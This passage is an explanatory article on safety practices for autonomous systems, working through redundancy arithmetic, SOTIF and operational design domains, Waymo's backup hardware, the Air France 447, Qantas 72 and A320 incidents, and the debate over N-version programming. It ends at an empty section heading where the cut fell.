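# Redundancy, testing and disclosure of limitations as safety practices for autonomous systems

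## Why can an autonomous system not be made completely safe?

An autonomous system is a machine that senses its surroundings, chooses its own actions and carries them out with little or no human oversight. Examples include driverless cars, inspection drones, uncrewed ships and some spacecraft. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026), a report from a workshop of verification and robotics researchers, describes the assurance of such systems (justifying confidence in them) as unresolved, because sophisticated reasoning in a complex environment makes behaviour hard to predict. Some chance of harm therefore remains after the developers have done their work. Developers manage it by fitting backup hardware (redundancy), testing the system before and during use, and disclosing what it cannot do.

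*Closing the gaps* (Burton and McDermid, 2023), a study of safety assurance for automated driving, uses the word "automation" instead of "autonomy", which might suggest a machine that revises its own goals. Burton and McDermid would keep such a machine out of safety-related work in open surroundings. A driverless taxi is autonomous only in the narrower sense that it chooses its lane, its speed and when to turn, while the passenger chooses the destination. The example used here is an electric taxi with cameras, radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses), which carries people around a single city with nobody at the wheel.

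### Risk and residual risk

A hazard is a condition that can lead to harm, for instance the taxi approaching a crossing without having detected the cyclist on it. Risk combines how probable the harm is with how severe it would be, and in the simplest version it is the product of the two. Srivastava (2026), in *R-BED*, a preprint on the evaluation of AI systems, splits the probability into two parts, which shows more clearly where a safety measure acts:

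expected loss = probability of a failure × probability that the failure leads to harm × average severity of that harm

In an invented example, the taxi's front lidar cuts out once in 10,000 trips, one cut-out in 100 ends in a collision, and the average collision costs $50,000. The expected loss is 0.0001 × 0.01 × $50,000, or 5 cents a trip. If engineers add a second lidar and only one cut-out in 1,000 then ends in a collision, the expected loss drops to half a cent. That half cent is what lidar failure contributes to the residual risk, the risk that remains after the developers have applied every safety measure they chose. A third lidar would reduce the loss again, but each measure only multiplies it by some fraction, and no real measure makes that fraction zero.

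Srivastava offers the formula only as an accounting identity, has not validated the wider framework, and counts harm that occurs without any failure separately (a taxi that brakes correctly for a child may still injure an unbelted passenger). The formula's product can also hide differences people care about. It might be the same for ten thousand scraped bumpers as for one death, which is one reason aviation regulators set a separate maximum probability for each class of severity.

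### Three sources of failure

A random hardware fault occurs when a part breaks at an unpredictable time. The power supply of a driverless taxi's main computer might burn out at 40 miles an hour, while the identical part in another taxi lasts six more years. Redundancy mainly addresses such faults. Two separate power supplies seldom burn out in the same minute, so if one fails, the other can keep the computer running.

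A design fault is a mistake in the specification, the software or the design, and every copy of the system has it. If a programmer got the formula for stopping distance on a wet slope wrong, the whole fleet will brake too late on wet slopes, even if each vehicle has a backup computer running the same program. Developers look for such mistakes mainly by testing, and aviation has longer experience with this. According to *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance for makers of large aircraft, engineers traditionally caught design errors with exhaustive tests and direct inspection. That can still work for a simple device with few functions. For complex or highly integrated systems, exhaustive testing may be impossible, because nobody can determine all the states the system can get into, or impractical, because there would be too many tests to run.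 Manufacturers may then rely on development assurance, a disciplined process of stating requirements, checking that they are complete and correct, and verifying the design against them, with more rigour where a malfunction would do more damage. This process is meant to minimise errors, but it cannot prove that none are left.

The remaining source is the performance limitation, a situation that the system handles wrongly even though every part works and the program runs as written. For example, a low evening sun washes out the camera image, and the taxi's software classifies a pedestrian as a shadow. Testing is again the main way to find such cases, but checking the program against its specification is not enough, because the specification itself may be inadequate. Burton and McDermid use the term "semantic gap" for the difference between what people intend a system to do and what they manage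 to specify. A human driver can interpret "drive considerately past a school" without help, but engineers have to turn it into speeds, distances and rules of priority, which will not fit every case.

Two international standards for road vehicles cover different kinds of hazard. ISO 26262 covers hazards from faults in a vehicle's electrical and electronic systems. ISO 21448 (*Road vehicles*, 2022) covers hazards from insufficient specification or performance, including reasonably foreseeable misuse. The distinction can be confusing, because most people would call an incomplete specification a design fault, but it falls under ISO 21448. That standard excludes cybersecurity threats and deliberate abuse, so a taxi could satisfy both standards and still be vulnerable to hacking.

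ISO 21448 defines the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF) as the absence of *unreasonable* risk, so even a system that meets this definition may not be completely safe. Who decides what is reasonable is a separate question.

Disclosure helps people deal with the limitations that remain after redundancy and testing. If the operator of an autonomous taxi tells the city that the taxi cannot interpret a police officer's hand signals, the police can plan around it. The limitation is still there, but fewer people will run into it unprepared. However, an operator can only disclose limitations that it has found.

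### Known and unknown situations

ISO 21448 sorts the situations a vehicle may meet into four areas, according to whether the vehicle handles them safely and whether the developers know about them. The examples below apply these areas to the taxi.

| | Known to the developers | Unknown to the developers |
|---|---|---|
| **Safe** | The car ahead brakes on a dry road, and the taxi stops behind it | A carnival float blocks the street; nobody planned for one, but the taxi waits |
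| **Unsafe** | Low sun hides the traffic light at one west-facing junction | A polished tanker reflects the empty lane beside it, and the software takes the reflection for open road |

Strictly, the tanker now belongs in the left-hand column, because somebody had to imagine it to put it in the table. The method is meant to move situations in this way. Ansys' *What is SOTIF*, an explainer from a vendor of simulation software, says teams should reduce the unknown unsafe situations, above all by turning unknown situations into known ones. Engineers search for triggering conditions, the circumstances that expose a weakness in the system. When they find one, they change the design or restrict the conditions in which the vehicle operates. Each find makes the unknown unsafe area a little smaller, and the engineers keep searching.

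To show that the area is *empty*, the developers would need a complete list of situations, which doesn't exist for an open environment such as a city street. Suppose they describe a street scene by only 20 features (light, rain, road surface, the nearest pedestrian's clothing and so on), with five possible values each. That makes 5²⁰ combinations, about 95 trillion, and a simulator that ran one every second would need some three million years. Many of the combinations are harmless or absurd, and clever sampling can skip most of them. But the count includes only the features that somebody thought to list, and the one that makes the polished tanker dangerous is not among them. Burton and McDermid class this as ontological uncertainty, complete ignorance of some relevant aspect of the system, which only measures from outside the system can resolve.

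Road testing cannot establish that a system is completely safe either. A million miles without a surprise is some evidence that surprises are rare, but it cannot show that they will never happen. Situations that were safe last year may also become unsafe when a new kind of scooter comes on the market, the city repaints its bus lanes, or the developers release a software update.

Burton and McDermid conclude that some unknown triggering conditions will inevitably remain in complex systems of this kind. Developers have to argue that these conditions are acceptably unlikely to cause harm, but Burton and McDermid point out that ISO 21448 has no guidance on how to set a numerical limit for that likelihood. They propose supplementing robustness against foreseen events with resilience, the capacity of a system to absorb events that nobody foresaw.

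The remaining risk need not be large. Burton and McDermid acknowledge that people already speak of fully autonomous systems in rail and in factories, where the surroundings are relatively controlled. Barriers such as fences keep out most things the designers did not anticipate.

### The operational design domain and the levels of automation

Developers of road vehicles cannot fence off a city, so they limit the conditions of use. The operational design domain is the set of conditions for which they design a system, such as roads, speeds, weather and times of day. The taxi's domain might be the mapped streets of one city, up to 45 miles an hour, by day and night, without snow or thick fog. Each exclusion removes many situations, both known and unknown, so limiting the domain probably takes less effort than any other safety measure for the risk it removes. It also makes the taxi less useful,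 and it depends on the taxi detecting the edge of its domain, for example when fog comes in halfway through a trip. The domain does not completely describe what happens inside it, and Burton and McDermid count the difficulty of modelling it fully among the sources of uncertainty.

How much of the driving the machine does depends on its level of automation. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the usual reference, defines six levels, from Level 0 (no driving automation) to Level 5 (full driving automation). The most important division is between Levels 2 and 3. Levels 1 and 2 are driver assistance, in which the system steers, controls speed, or does both, while a human driver watches the road and does the rest of the driving. At Levels 3 to 5, an automated driving system performs the entire driving task while it is on. At Level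 3, a person must still be ready to take over on request. At Level 4, which includes driverless taxis, the system doesn't need that person within its operational design domain, and at Level 5 it would not need one on any road that a human can drive.

An SAE level describes the feature in use at a given moment, so one car can be at Level 2 on the motorway and at Level 0 in the car park. The levels are also based on the *expected* role of the human. SAE International specifies that a driver who ignores the road while using Level 1 cruise control still has the role of driver. Human attention is therefore one of the safety measures in driver assistance, and the residual risk depends on whether the driver watches the road. The taxi has no driver, so its hardware and software have to deal with whatever comes up, with at most some advice from remote staff.

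### Two yardsticks

Aviation has the best-known numerical target for failure. For large aircraft, the FAA asks that the average probability of each catastrophic failure condition, meaning one that would kill several people and usually destroy the aircraft, be on the order of one in a billion per flight hour or less. A billion hours is about 114,000 years of continuous flight. The limits are looser for less severe conditions, on the order of one in 10 million for a hazardous condition, which may seriously injure or kill a small number of people, and one in 100,000 for a major one, which significantly reduces safety margins. The FAA also requires that no single failure lead to a catastrophe, regardless of probability, which is a major reason airliners carry so much duplicate equipment.

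British regulators derived the one-in-a-billion figure in the 1960s, during work on Concorde. They took the rate of severe accidents to be about one per million flight hours and guessed that aircraft systems caused a tenth of them, which gave a limit of one per 10 million hours for all system failures together. Because adding up every hazard was impractical, they assumed that an aircraft had no more than 100 catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share, one per billion hours. The FAA keeps the figure because the results in service have been acceptable. It warns that the figure is not a goal for the accident rate, and that a calculation that meets it is not enough if experience indicates that the failure can occur.

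Road vehicle safety is usually measured in deaths per 100 million vehicle miles. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, projected a US rate of 1.10 for 2025 in its *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities And Fatality Rate* (2026). That is 36,640 deaths, or one in about 91 million miles. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities in First Half* (2026) gives a rate of 1.02 for January to June 2026, with an estimated 16,750 deaths. This rate is best compared with the 1.05 for the same months of 2025, because the second half of the year is usually deadlier.

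The two figures measure different things. The aviation figure is a design target for one failure condition in one type of aircraft. The road figure counts actual deaths from all causes, including drunk driving and worn tyres, and covers pedestrians as well as people in vehicles. At an assumed average speed of 30 miles an hour, one death in 91 million miles is one in about three million hours of driving. That rate is about 330 times the maximum set by the aviation target, but the ratio is a poor measure of how much safer flying is.

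The road figure is also an average over places with very different rates. For the first quarter of 2026, NHTSA estimated the rate at 0.49 in Massachusetts and 1.55 in Arizona. A taxi fleet that matched the national average would therefore compare well with other traffic in Phoenix but poorly in Boston.

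## How much safety does duplicate hardware buy?

In the earlier example, a second lidar cut the expected loss from lidar failure to a tenth, but that figure was invented. With real parts, the gain could be a factor of thousands or close to nothing, depending mainly on whether something detects the broken part in time and how often a single cause breaks both parts at once.

### Parallel channels, spares and votes

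A channel is one of the parallel means of performing a function. The simplest redundant design runs two channels all the time, and either is enough by itself. Suppose the taxi has two steering motors and each fails on one trip in 100, a far higher rate than any real motor's. If the failures are independent, meaning that one motor's failure doesn't make the other's more likely, both motors fail on 1/100 × 1/100 of trips, or one in 10,000.

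A standby spare takes over only when the main channel fails, like the spare wheel in a car. It may wear more slowly than a part in constant use. But the design also needs a detector to identify the failure and a switch to bring in the spare, and both can fail too.

Pairs work well when a broken channel simply goes dead. They work less well when it keeps producing wrong numbers. If one of the taxi's speed sensors reads 30 miles an hour and the other reads 45, the software can establish that one of them is wrong, but not which. Engineers solve this with a third channel and a vote:

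1. Three channels measure or calculate the same quantity.
2. A component called a voter compares the three results.
3. The voter passes on the value that at least two channels share or, for measurements that never match exactly, the middle one.
4. The software ignores the odd channel out until a mechanic replaces it.

In *Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?*, Daniels (2026), an engineer who helped write the aviation industry's software standard, calls this kind of redundancy the main protection in aircraft electronics against bit flips, in which a high-energy particle changes a 0 to a 1 in a chip, or the reverse. If a particle upsets one of the three channels, the other two still agree.

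To find out how much the vote gains, let R be the probability that one channel works for the whole trip, and assume again that failures are independent. The majority is right in two cases:

- All three channels work, with probability R³.
- Exactly two work, with probability 3R²(1 − R). The 3 is there because any one of the three channels may be the broken one.

The sum is R³ + 3R² − 3R³, which simplifies to 3R² − 2R³. For R = 0.99 this gives 2.9403 − 1.9406 = 0.9997, so the failure probability falls from 1 in 100 to about 3 in 10,000.

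| R | One channel fails | The majority fails |
|---|---|---|
| 0.999 | 1 in 1,000 | 3 in 1,000,000 |
| 0.99 | 1 in 100 | 3 in 10,000 |
| 0.9 | 10 in 100 | 2.8 in 100 |
| 0.5 | 50 in 100 | 50 in 100 |
| 0.4 | 60 in 100 | 65 in 100 |

Voting therefore helps most when the parts are already good. At R = 0.5 it gains nothing, and below that it lowers reliability, because each channel is wrong more often than right and the majority usually is too. Even at 0.99, the voted triple fails three times as often as a pair in which either channel is enough, because there are three ways to lose two of its three channels. In return, voting makes it possible to tell which reading is wrong. The voter can also fail. If it breaks on one trip in 10,000, the total failure rate rises from about 3 in 10,000 to about 4.

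R also falls with time. If a part fails at a constant rate and lasts 10,000 hours on average, three of them with a voter and no repairs last only about 8,300 hours on average, because the system loses its majority at the second failure. The triple is more reliable than a single part for roughly the first 6,900 hours and less reliable afterwards. It therefore suits an aircraft or a taxi that returns to a workshop often, provided someone replaces the first broken channel before the second one breaks.

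### Faults that nobody detects

A standby spare is useful only if the detector recognises that the main channel has failed. Engineers call the share of faults it recognises the coverage, written c. If q is the probability that the main channel fails and s the probability that the spare doesn't work when called on, then

probability of losing the function = q × [(1 − c) + c × s]

With q and s both at 1 in 100 and perfect coverage, the probability of system failure is 1 in 10,000. If the detector misses one fault in 100, the probability doubles to about 2 in 10,000. If it misses one in ten, the probability rises to about 11 in 10,000, with more than nine-tenths of that coming from undetected faults. A better spare would barely help then, so the engineers should work on the detector.

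The spare can also fail, and without a test nobody will notice a broken backup brake until the main brake fails too. Suppose the backup fails on average once in 10,000 hours of driving. If the taxi tests it every morning and drives 12 hours a day, the backup is out of order about 0.06% of the time. If a mechanic tests it once a year, after some 4,000 hours, it is out of order about 18% of the time. With the same hardware, the yearly test leaves the passenger about 300 times as likely to be riding without a working backup.

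Designers can write self-tests only for faults they have thought of. An airliner accident in 2008, described below, began when a unit developed a type of fault that its self-tests did not check for.

### Fail-safe and fail-operational

Many machines respond to a fault by switching off. A factory robot that loses a sensor can cut the power to its arm, and the worst result is lost production. This fail-safe design requires fault detection but not necessarily a second means of doing the job.

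Switching off a taxi's steering at 40 miles an hour would be unsafe, because the taxi needs about six seconds to stop with fairly gentle braking and something has to steer it until then. A driverless vehicle therefore needs fail-operational steering and braking, which keep working after a fault, perhaps at a reduced level.

When a power-assisted system fails in an ordinary car, the driver can still physically turn the wheel or press the brake, as Webb, Smith and colleagues (2020) point out in *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations*. They were writing for Waymo, the Alphabet company that runs driverless taxis in US cities. Without a driver, they explain, the automated driving system must detect when part of the steering or brakes fails and keep enough control to stop the vehicle safely. They considered duplicate steering and braking actuators (the motors and valves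 that do the physical work) necessary because of the failure rates of the single systems then on the market, but they did not publish those rates.

A fail-operational vehicle does not have to finish its trip after a fault. A few more minutes of limited control would be enough for most functions of a taxi. An airliner over an ocean may need hours, which is one reason aircraft tend to carry more duplicate equipment than cars.

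### Waymo's backups

Waymo has listed its backups on an undated page:

- **Braking.** If the primary braking system fails, a full secondary system engages. Either one can stop the vehicle.
- **Steering.** The steering has a duplicated drive motor system, with independent controllers and separate power supplies. Either side can steer alone.
- **Power.** Each critical driving system has an independent power source, so that a single power failure or broken circuit doesn't disable it.
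- **Computing.** A secondary computer runs in the background all the time and brings the vehicle to a safe stop if it detects a failure of the primary one.
- **Collision avoidance.** Independent systems scan the road immediately ahead and behind, and slow or stop the vehicle if the primary system does not respond to an object.
- **Position.** Two inertial units, which track the vehicle's motion, cross-check each other, and either can take over from the other.

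When a system has only two of a component, such as inertial units, a cross-check can reveal that they disagree but not which one is right. To choose between the inertial units, the system needs further evidence, such as a self-test or a comparison with the wheel speeds. Waymo does not explain how its system chooses.

The backup computer had a limited role in these earlier descriptions. Webb and colleagues likewise describe an additional computer that could bring the vehicle to a safe stop if the main one failed. Waymo's *A look under our trunk* (August 2026) describes a more ambitious design, a computer built like "two independent engines". The two halves normally operate as one unit running full parallel workloads, and if one has a fault, the other takes over. Keeping both halves in use has an advantage over an idle spare, because a fault in either is likely to show up at once. The surviving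 half also appears able to drive the car, while the older backup could only stop it. However, Waymo does not specify how far the vehicle would go on one half, or whether it would drive any less capably.

The computer connects directly to the vehicle's liquid cooling system, and if both halves depended on one coolant loop, a leak could overheat both. Webb and colleagues mention that Waymo upgraded the redundancy of the power, networking and thermal systems in its base vehicles, so its engineers evidently considered this kind of problem, but the company has not published a layout that would let an outsider check. The Next Web's *Waymo built its own robotaxi chip and published its supplier list* called the 2026 post a substantial opening for a firm that discloses very little about its hardware. All of these descriptions come from the developer, and none gives a failure rate for any channel,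 so nobody outside Waymo can put numbers from its fleet into the formulas above.

### Splitting a strict requirement between channels

Redundancy can also make development cheaper. ISO 26262, the standard for faults in vehicle electronics, grades hazards by how severe the harm would be, how often the vehicle is in a situation where it could occur, and how well the people involved could control it. The grades, called automotive safety integrity levels (ASILs), run from A to D, with D requiring the most rigorous specification, review and testing. Below A, ordinary quality management is enough.

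Unintended loss of steering in a driverless taxi would probably rate a D. If two channels can each meet the safety requirement alone, the standard allows developers to divide the D between the channels. They may build both channels to level B, one to C and the other to A, or one to D and the other under ordinary quality management. The reasoning is that a development mistake in one channel does no harm unless the other channel fails at the same time. Two B-level channels may be easier to build than one D-level channel, especially if a supplier already sells a B-level part.

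The developers may split the requirement between two channels only if the channels are independent. They have to analyse what could make both fail together, and they cannot claim the split if the two steering controllers share a power cable. The combined design must also meet the original limits on random hardware faults, so the developers still have to calculate how often both channels break.

Webb and colleagues report that Waymo learned from ISO 26262 but did not rely on it strictly. They considered the standard an imperfect fit for a Level 4 system, partly because analysing items separately might be less useful than analysing how they interact. The controllability rating is also awkward to apply to a driverless taxi, since in an ordinary car it is mostly the driver who brings a fault under control.

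### Common-cause failure and the beta factor

All the favourable figures so far assume that channels fail independently. In practice, channels share a vehicle, the weather, a parts supplier and a mechanic. If water floods the compartment that holds both steering controllers, or the mechanic fits the same wrong connector to each, the taxi loses both. When one shared cause makes several channels fail, it is called a common-cause failure.

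The simplest way to include it in the arithmetic is the beta-factor model. It divides a channel's failures into those that affect that channel alone and a fraction, β (beta), that disables every channel at once. For a pair of which either is enough:

probability that both fail ≈ βq + [(1 − β)q]²

If each of two channels has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing and 5% of those failures disable both, the chance of a shared failure is 0.05 × 0.0001, or 5 in a million. The chance that both fail separately is about 9 in a billion, which is small enough to ignore, so the pair fails about 5 times in a million. Fully independent channels would fail together once in 100 million, so the shared failures make the pair about 500 times more likely to fail.

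The duplicated system is still 20 times better than one channel, which is about the most that extra copies can achieve here, because the gain can never exceed 1/β. A third identical channel would cut the independent part to about one in a trillion but leave the 5 in a million from shared causes unchanged. To improve safety further, the engineers have to reduce β. They can put the channels in different parts of the vehicle, give them separate power and cooling, have different people maintain them, or build them differently, with several kinds of sensor or several versions of the software.

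Three independent channels of this quality would beat aviation's target of one failure in a billion by a factor of a thousand. If some failures are shared, the channels meet the target only when no more than one failure in 100,000 is shared. Nobody could measure such a small fraction directly, because that would take hundreds of thousands of recorded channel failures. Engineers usually estimate the fraction, β, from experience with similar equipment or from checklists about separation and diversity, so the number that most affects the result often has the least evidence behind it.

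The model also treats β as a constant, but real channels may fail almost independently on most days and fail together in one kind of weather.

### Air France 447: three probes in the same ice

An Airbus A330 measures its airspeed with three Pitot probes, tubes that face into the airflow and register its pressure. Each probe supplies a separate system, and the three systems function independently, according to the *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) by BEA, the French air accident investigation agency. The probe heaters also have three separate controllers.

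The flight control computers normally use the middle of the three speeds. If one speed deviates too far from the other two, the computers reject it and use the average of the remaining pair. If those two then differ too much, the computers reject them as well and switch to alternate law, a mode with fewer automatic protections. They also switch to alternate law if the speed they are using falls by more than 30 knots in one second, which catches some cases where several probes fail together.

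On 1 June 2009, an A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris was cruising over the Atlantic when ice crystals probably blocked its airspeed probes. BEA explains that such crystals bounce off the outside of a probe but can enter the tube, and in large enough numbers they collect faster than the heater can melt them. The heating controllers showed no malfunction. The air contained more ice than the probes were designed and qualified to handle, and all three probes were exposed to it.

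The measured speeds became inconsistent, the autopilot disconnected, and the aircraft went into alternate law. A probe blocked in such conditions usually clears within a minute or two. But the pilots made control inputs that destabilised the flight path, and they did not connect the loss of airspeed readings with the procedure for it. They never recognised that the aircraft had stalled, meaning that its wings had lost much of their lift. The aircraft hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, and all 228 people on board died.

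The voting partly worked, because the computers detected the disagreement and stopped using the bad speeds. If two probes had iced over in the same way while the third stayed clear, the same rule could have rejected the one correct speed. The redundancy could not supply a good airspeed, and the design relied on the crew to manage without one. BEA's account of the causes is mostly about what the crew did next, so it would be wrong to blame the accident on common-cause failure alone. A driverless taxi, however, has no crew to hand over to, and heavy snow could cover all of its cameras in the same few minutes.

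### Qantas 72: one bad unit out of three

In October 2008 another A330, flying from Singapore to Perth, suddenly pitched nose-down at 37,000 feet. *In-flight upset* (2011), the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's final report, traces the event to one of the plane's three air data units. The unit had started sending brief false values, or spikes, probably because its processor paired the value of one quantity with the label of another. It marked the false air data as valid and displayed no relevant fault message. The other two units worked normally throughout the flight.

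One faulty unit made the aircraft pitch down even though the aircraft had three. The flight control computers compared all three units' values for the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. When the values agreed, the computers used the average of the first two. If one of those two suddenly deviated, the computers ignored the new readings and used a stored value for 1.2 seconds. This worked for a single spike, but the computers could accept a second one that arrived 1.2 seconds after the first. They then commanded the nose down for less than two seconds, which threw almost everyone who wasn't wearing a seat belt against the ceiling. At least 110 passengers and nine crew members were injured, 12 people seriously.

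Using the middle of the three values, as the same aircraft type did for airspeed, would have kept the result between the two good readings whatever the bad unit sent. The benefit of the third unit therefore depended on a few lines of logic, and the developers had not found the gap in that logic through their reviews, simulations and tests in the early 1990s. The Boeing 737 MAX's automatic trim function originally relied on one such sensor at a time, so it did not compare readings at all.

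The ATSB also found that the same unit, on the same aircraft, had sent spikes of this kind two years earlier. It performed normally after a restart, so a unit with a hidden weakness went back into service as one of three supposedly sound channels. Its built-in tests covered almost every potential problem but were not designed to detect this one.

The ATSB counted three occurrences of the failure in more than 128 million hours of operation of these units. Only this one led to a pitch-down, in over 28 million flight hours of the A330 and A340. The ATSB classed the effect as hazardous, and the limit for hazardous effects is on the order of one in 10 million hours. The design had therefore met its numerical requirement, but Airbus still redesigned the logic.

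### The A320 recall of November 2025

On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue Airbus A320 flying from Cancún to Newark pitched down in smooth air at 35,000 feet. NTSB Reports (2025), an independent site that reproduces US National Transportation Safety Board records, puts the altitude loss at only about 100 feet, but four flight attendants and 18 passengers had minor injuries. Airbus's preliminary assessment identified a concern with the software design of the elevator aileron computer, which helps move the control surfaces on the wings and tail, as a possible contributing factor.

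Regulators acted within a month. EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026), the current version of the European order, keeps the emergency requirement that airlines replace or modify the affected computers before the next flight, except for short flights to a repair base without passengers. EASA warned that, in the worst case, the elevator, which controls pitch, could move without a command and overstress the aircraft's structure. FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026) covers 2,007 US aircraft, of which about 550 might need the change, at an estimated three hours of labour and $255 each. SIDC's *Single Event Upset*, from a Belgian centre that monitors solar activity, gives a worldwide figure of around 6,000 aircraft.

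Airbus attributed the problem to intense solar radiation, which it said "may corrupt data critical to the functioning of flight controls" (Runway Girl Network, *EASA issues Emergency AD for software fix on A320 Family aircraft*). Neither directive mentions radiation, and the US investigators had not announced a cause when EASA reissued its order in July 2026.

If radiation was involved, the redundancy should have handled it, since a particle normally upsets only one channel. Daniels can only guess why it didn't. He suspects that a recent software version added a function that the other channels did not cross-check, and that the software kept too few protected copies of its critical data. The remedy was to return to the previous version, which fits this explanation but doesn't prove it. The change from one computer to another may also have contributed. BEA's *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered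 N605JB operated by JetBlue on 30/10/2025*, a notice based on preliminary US data, reports that the pitch-down lasted four to five seconds and occurred during a likely switchover between two of these computers.

Every computer with that software version had the same weakness, including both computers on any one aircraft, so a programme that replaced suspect units with identical ones would not have helped. The failure was not common-cause in the usual sense, because the thousands of aircraft that shared the weakness did not pitch down together.

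### Does redundancy cause accidents of its own?

Some social scientists argue that backups can make a system more dangerous. The sociologist Charles Perrow, in *Normal Accidents* (1984), argued that serious accidents are to be expected in systems whose parts interact in complex ways and whose operators have little time to step in. Safety devices add parts and interactions, so in his view they can help cause the accidents they were meant to prevent.

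Scott Sagan, a political scientist, applied the idea to guards at nuclear sites in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004). In a passage that Farnam Street quotes, he warns that an added component can create an error that disables all the others, because "independence in theory (or in design) is not necessarily independence in fact". He also argued that people behave differently when they know there is a backup. A guard may leave a suspicious noise to the other guards, and managers may take risks they would have refused with only one layer of protection. Similarly, the taxi's operator might put off a brake repair because the second system still works. The reliability formulas don't include this effect, since q is defined as a property of the part.

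John Downer, a sociologist of technology, is more concerned with the calculation. His paper *When failure is an option* (2009) argues that aviation regulators judge complex systems through a "redundancy paradigm" whose ambiguities lead to imperfect predictions of how redundancy will work in practice. The beta factor is a good example, because a regulator can check that the failure probabilities were multiplied correctly but has to take much of the claim that the failures are independent on trust.

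The Airbus cases support parts of this criticism. On Qantas 72, the gap was in the logic that managed the three channels, which a simpler aircraft would not have needed, and a faulty unit had gone back into service. But an aircraft with a single air data unit could not have checked the false values against another unit, so the same spikes could have reached its controls more often. An extra channel can introduce a new way to fail and still prevent many more failures than it causes. The claim about risk-taking is harder to judge, because none of the three investigations centered on a crew or an airline that relied too heavily on a backup.

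Aviation's record is the strongest evidence for redundancy. The FAA has been satisfied with results in service, and even the fault in the A330's logic injured people on only one flight in 28 million hours. Aircraft with so many backups should not do this well if backups regularly created more danger than they removed. However, the record also reflects other aviation practices, such as maintenance, crew training and accident investigation, so we cannot tell from it how much of the safety comes from duplicate parts.

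In *The Aviation Paradox*, Downer (2016) accepts the safety record of airliners but doubts that anyone could have calculated it from their designs. He attributes the record largely to experience. Manufacturers change airliners slowly, airlines fly them for enormous numbers of hours, and the problems that each accident reveals are corrected. He does not think the same confidence is justified for nuclear reactors, which lack that history.

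Driverless taxis have a shorter operating history than airliners, though it is growing quickly. Waymo reports more than 200 million miles without a human driver, spread over more than one generation of hardware. At an assumed 30 miles an hour, that is nearly 7 million hours. A flaw that caused a failure as rarely as the one on Qantas 72, once in 28 million hours, would have had about a one-in-five chance of appearing in that time.

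## Does redundancy protect against design errors and misperception?

Two copies of the same program make the same mistake. If both of the taxi's computers have the faulty wet-slope formula, their results will match, so comparing them will not reveal the error. In the beta-factor model, β is 1 for such a fault, and the backup adds no protection. Redundant channels protect against a design fault only if their designs differ.

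### Writing the same program several times

In N-version programming, several teams write a program from the same requirements without consulting one another. The computer runs all the versions, and a voter outputs the majority result. Algirdas Avizienis, a computer scientist at UCLA and the method's main advocate, conjectured that separate teams would seldom make errors that show up at the same point. He suggested that the method might produce highly reliable software from versions that nobody had formally verified or tested.

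Some engineers went further and assumed that the versions would fail independently. The computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested this assumption in a study published in 1986, which they describe in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides, from radar data, whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students tested their own work, and each version then had to handle 200 typical inputs correctly to be accepted. Knight and Leveson ran the accepted versions on one million more inputs, generated to resemble realistic use.

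Six of the programs never failed, the average version failed on 7 inputs in 10,000, and the worst failed on 90 in 10,000. If failures were independent, a majority vote among three average versions would fail on about 3 × 0.0007² of the inputs, or 1.5 in a million. The actual average for groups of three was about 40 in a million. Voting therefore cut the failure rate to about a seventeenth of a single version's, but the groups still failed more than 20 times as often as they would have if failures were independent. Knight and Leveson rejected independence at the 99% confidence level, meaning that independent versions would produce this many joint failures less than 1% of the time.

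Copying doesn't explain the correlated failures. All of them involved versions from both universities, and some of the programmers worked 3,000 miles apart and did not know each other. One participant with more than ten years of professional experience made errors that coincided with those of a student who had none. Many of the faults behind the joint failures looked unrelated and were in different parts of the programs, but the same inputs exposed them.

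### The critics and the reply

Avizienis and three of his former students objected that the experiment had not used proper N-version programming. They considered the process casual because the student programmers had worked alone during a term, without imposed standards, on a small problem with a six-page specification, and the acceptance test was too short. They added that experiments at UCLA with a stricter process had produced different results. In one, six teams wrote flight-control software in six languages, and the researchers found only one pair of identical faults among the 82 they removed before acceptance.

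Knight and Leveson replied that counting identical faults does not answer the question, because two different faults can cause failures on the same input. They found no evidence that the UCLA researchers had tested whether failures were independent. The 200 inputs were only an entry check, and the resulting programs failed less often than those in the UCLA experiments with published failure rates. They had deliberately kept the specification short and left out how to solve the problem, which gave the programmers more room to differ, whereas UCLA's 64-page specification prescribed algorithms and even intermediate results. A NASA-led group that included one of the critics later ran 20 versions from a process much like UCLA's and also found that the failures were not independent.

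On the narrow question of independence, the evidence favours Knight and Leveson. They rejected independence only for their one program, and they did not call N-version programming useless. Bishop (1995), in *Review of Software Design Diversity*, accepts that nobody can assume independence, but suspects that the missile program was close to a worst case because it contains many OR conditions. If a program answers "yes" when any of 15 conditions is true, a version that wrongly evaluates one condition as false still gives the right answer as long as another condition is true. On the rare inputs where all the others are false, the hidden mistakes in every version appear together. Bishop estimates that this masking alone could make joint failures 10 to 100 times as frequent as they would be if the versions failed independently.

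The gain from voting varied widely in other experiments. For the NASA versions, Bishop reports that an average group of three failed less often than a single version by a factor of only four, but the failure rates Knight and Leveson list for the same experiment imply a factor of about 30. In a later flight-control experiment at the University of Iowa and the avionics company Rockwell, the average group of three was about 13 times as reliable as a single version after the first acceptance test. Of the 12 versions, 7 had no known faults after that test, and 11 had none after a second test.

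Diversity therefore works best when the versions are already good, just as voting works best with good hardware. Bishop calls the bet that most versions will be free of faults "essentially a gambling argument". The argument also leaves out other uses of the money. A company that pays three teams could instead pay one to test and analyse a single version much more thoroughly. Knight and Leveson knew of only one university experiment that had compared N-version programming with such alternatives.

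Separate teams also work from the same specification. In one project Bishop describes, experienced programmers in England, Norway and Finland each wrote a protection system for a nuclear reactor. When the researchers compared the finished programs, every fault they found came from omissions or ambiguities in the specification. Two of those faults appeared in two of the three programs. If the specification had included a wrong requirement, all three programs might have implemented it as written.

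### Why separate teams fail on the same inputs

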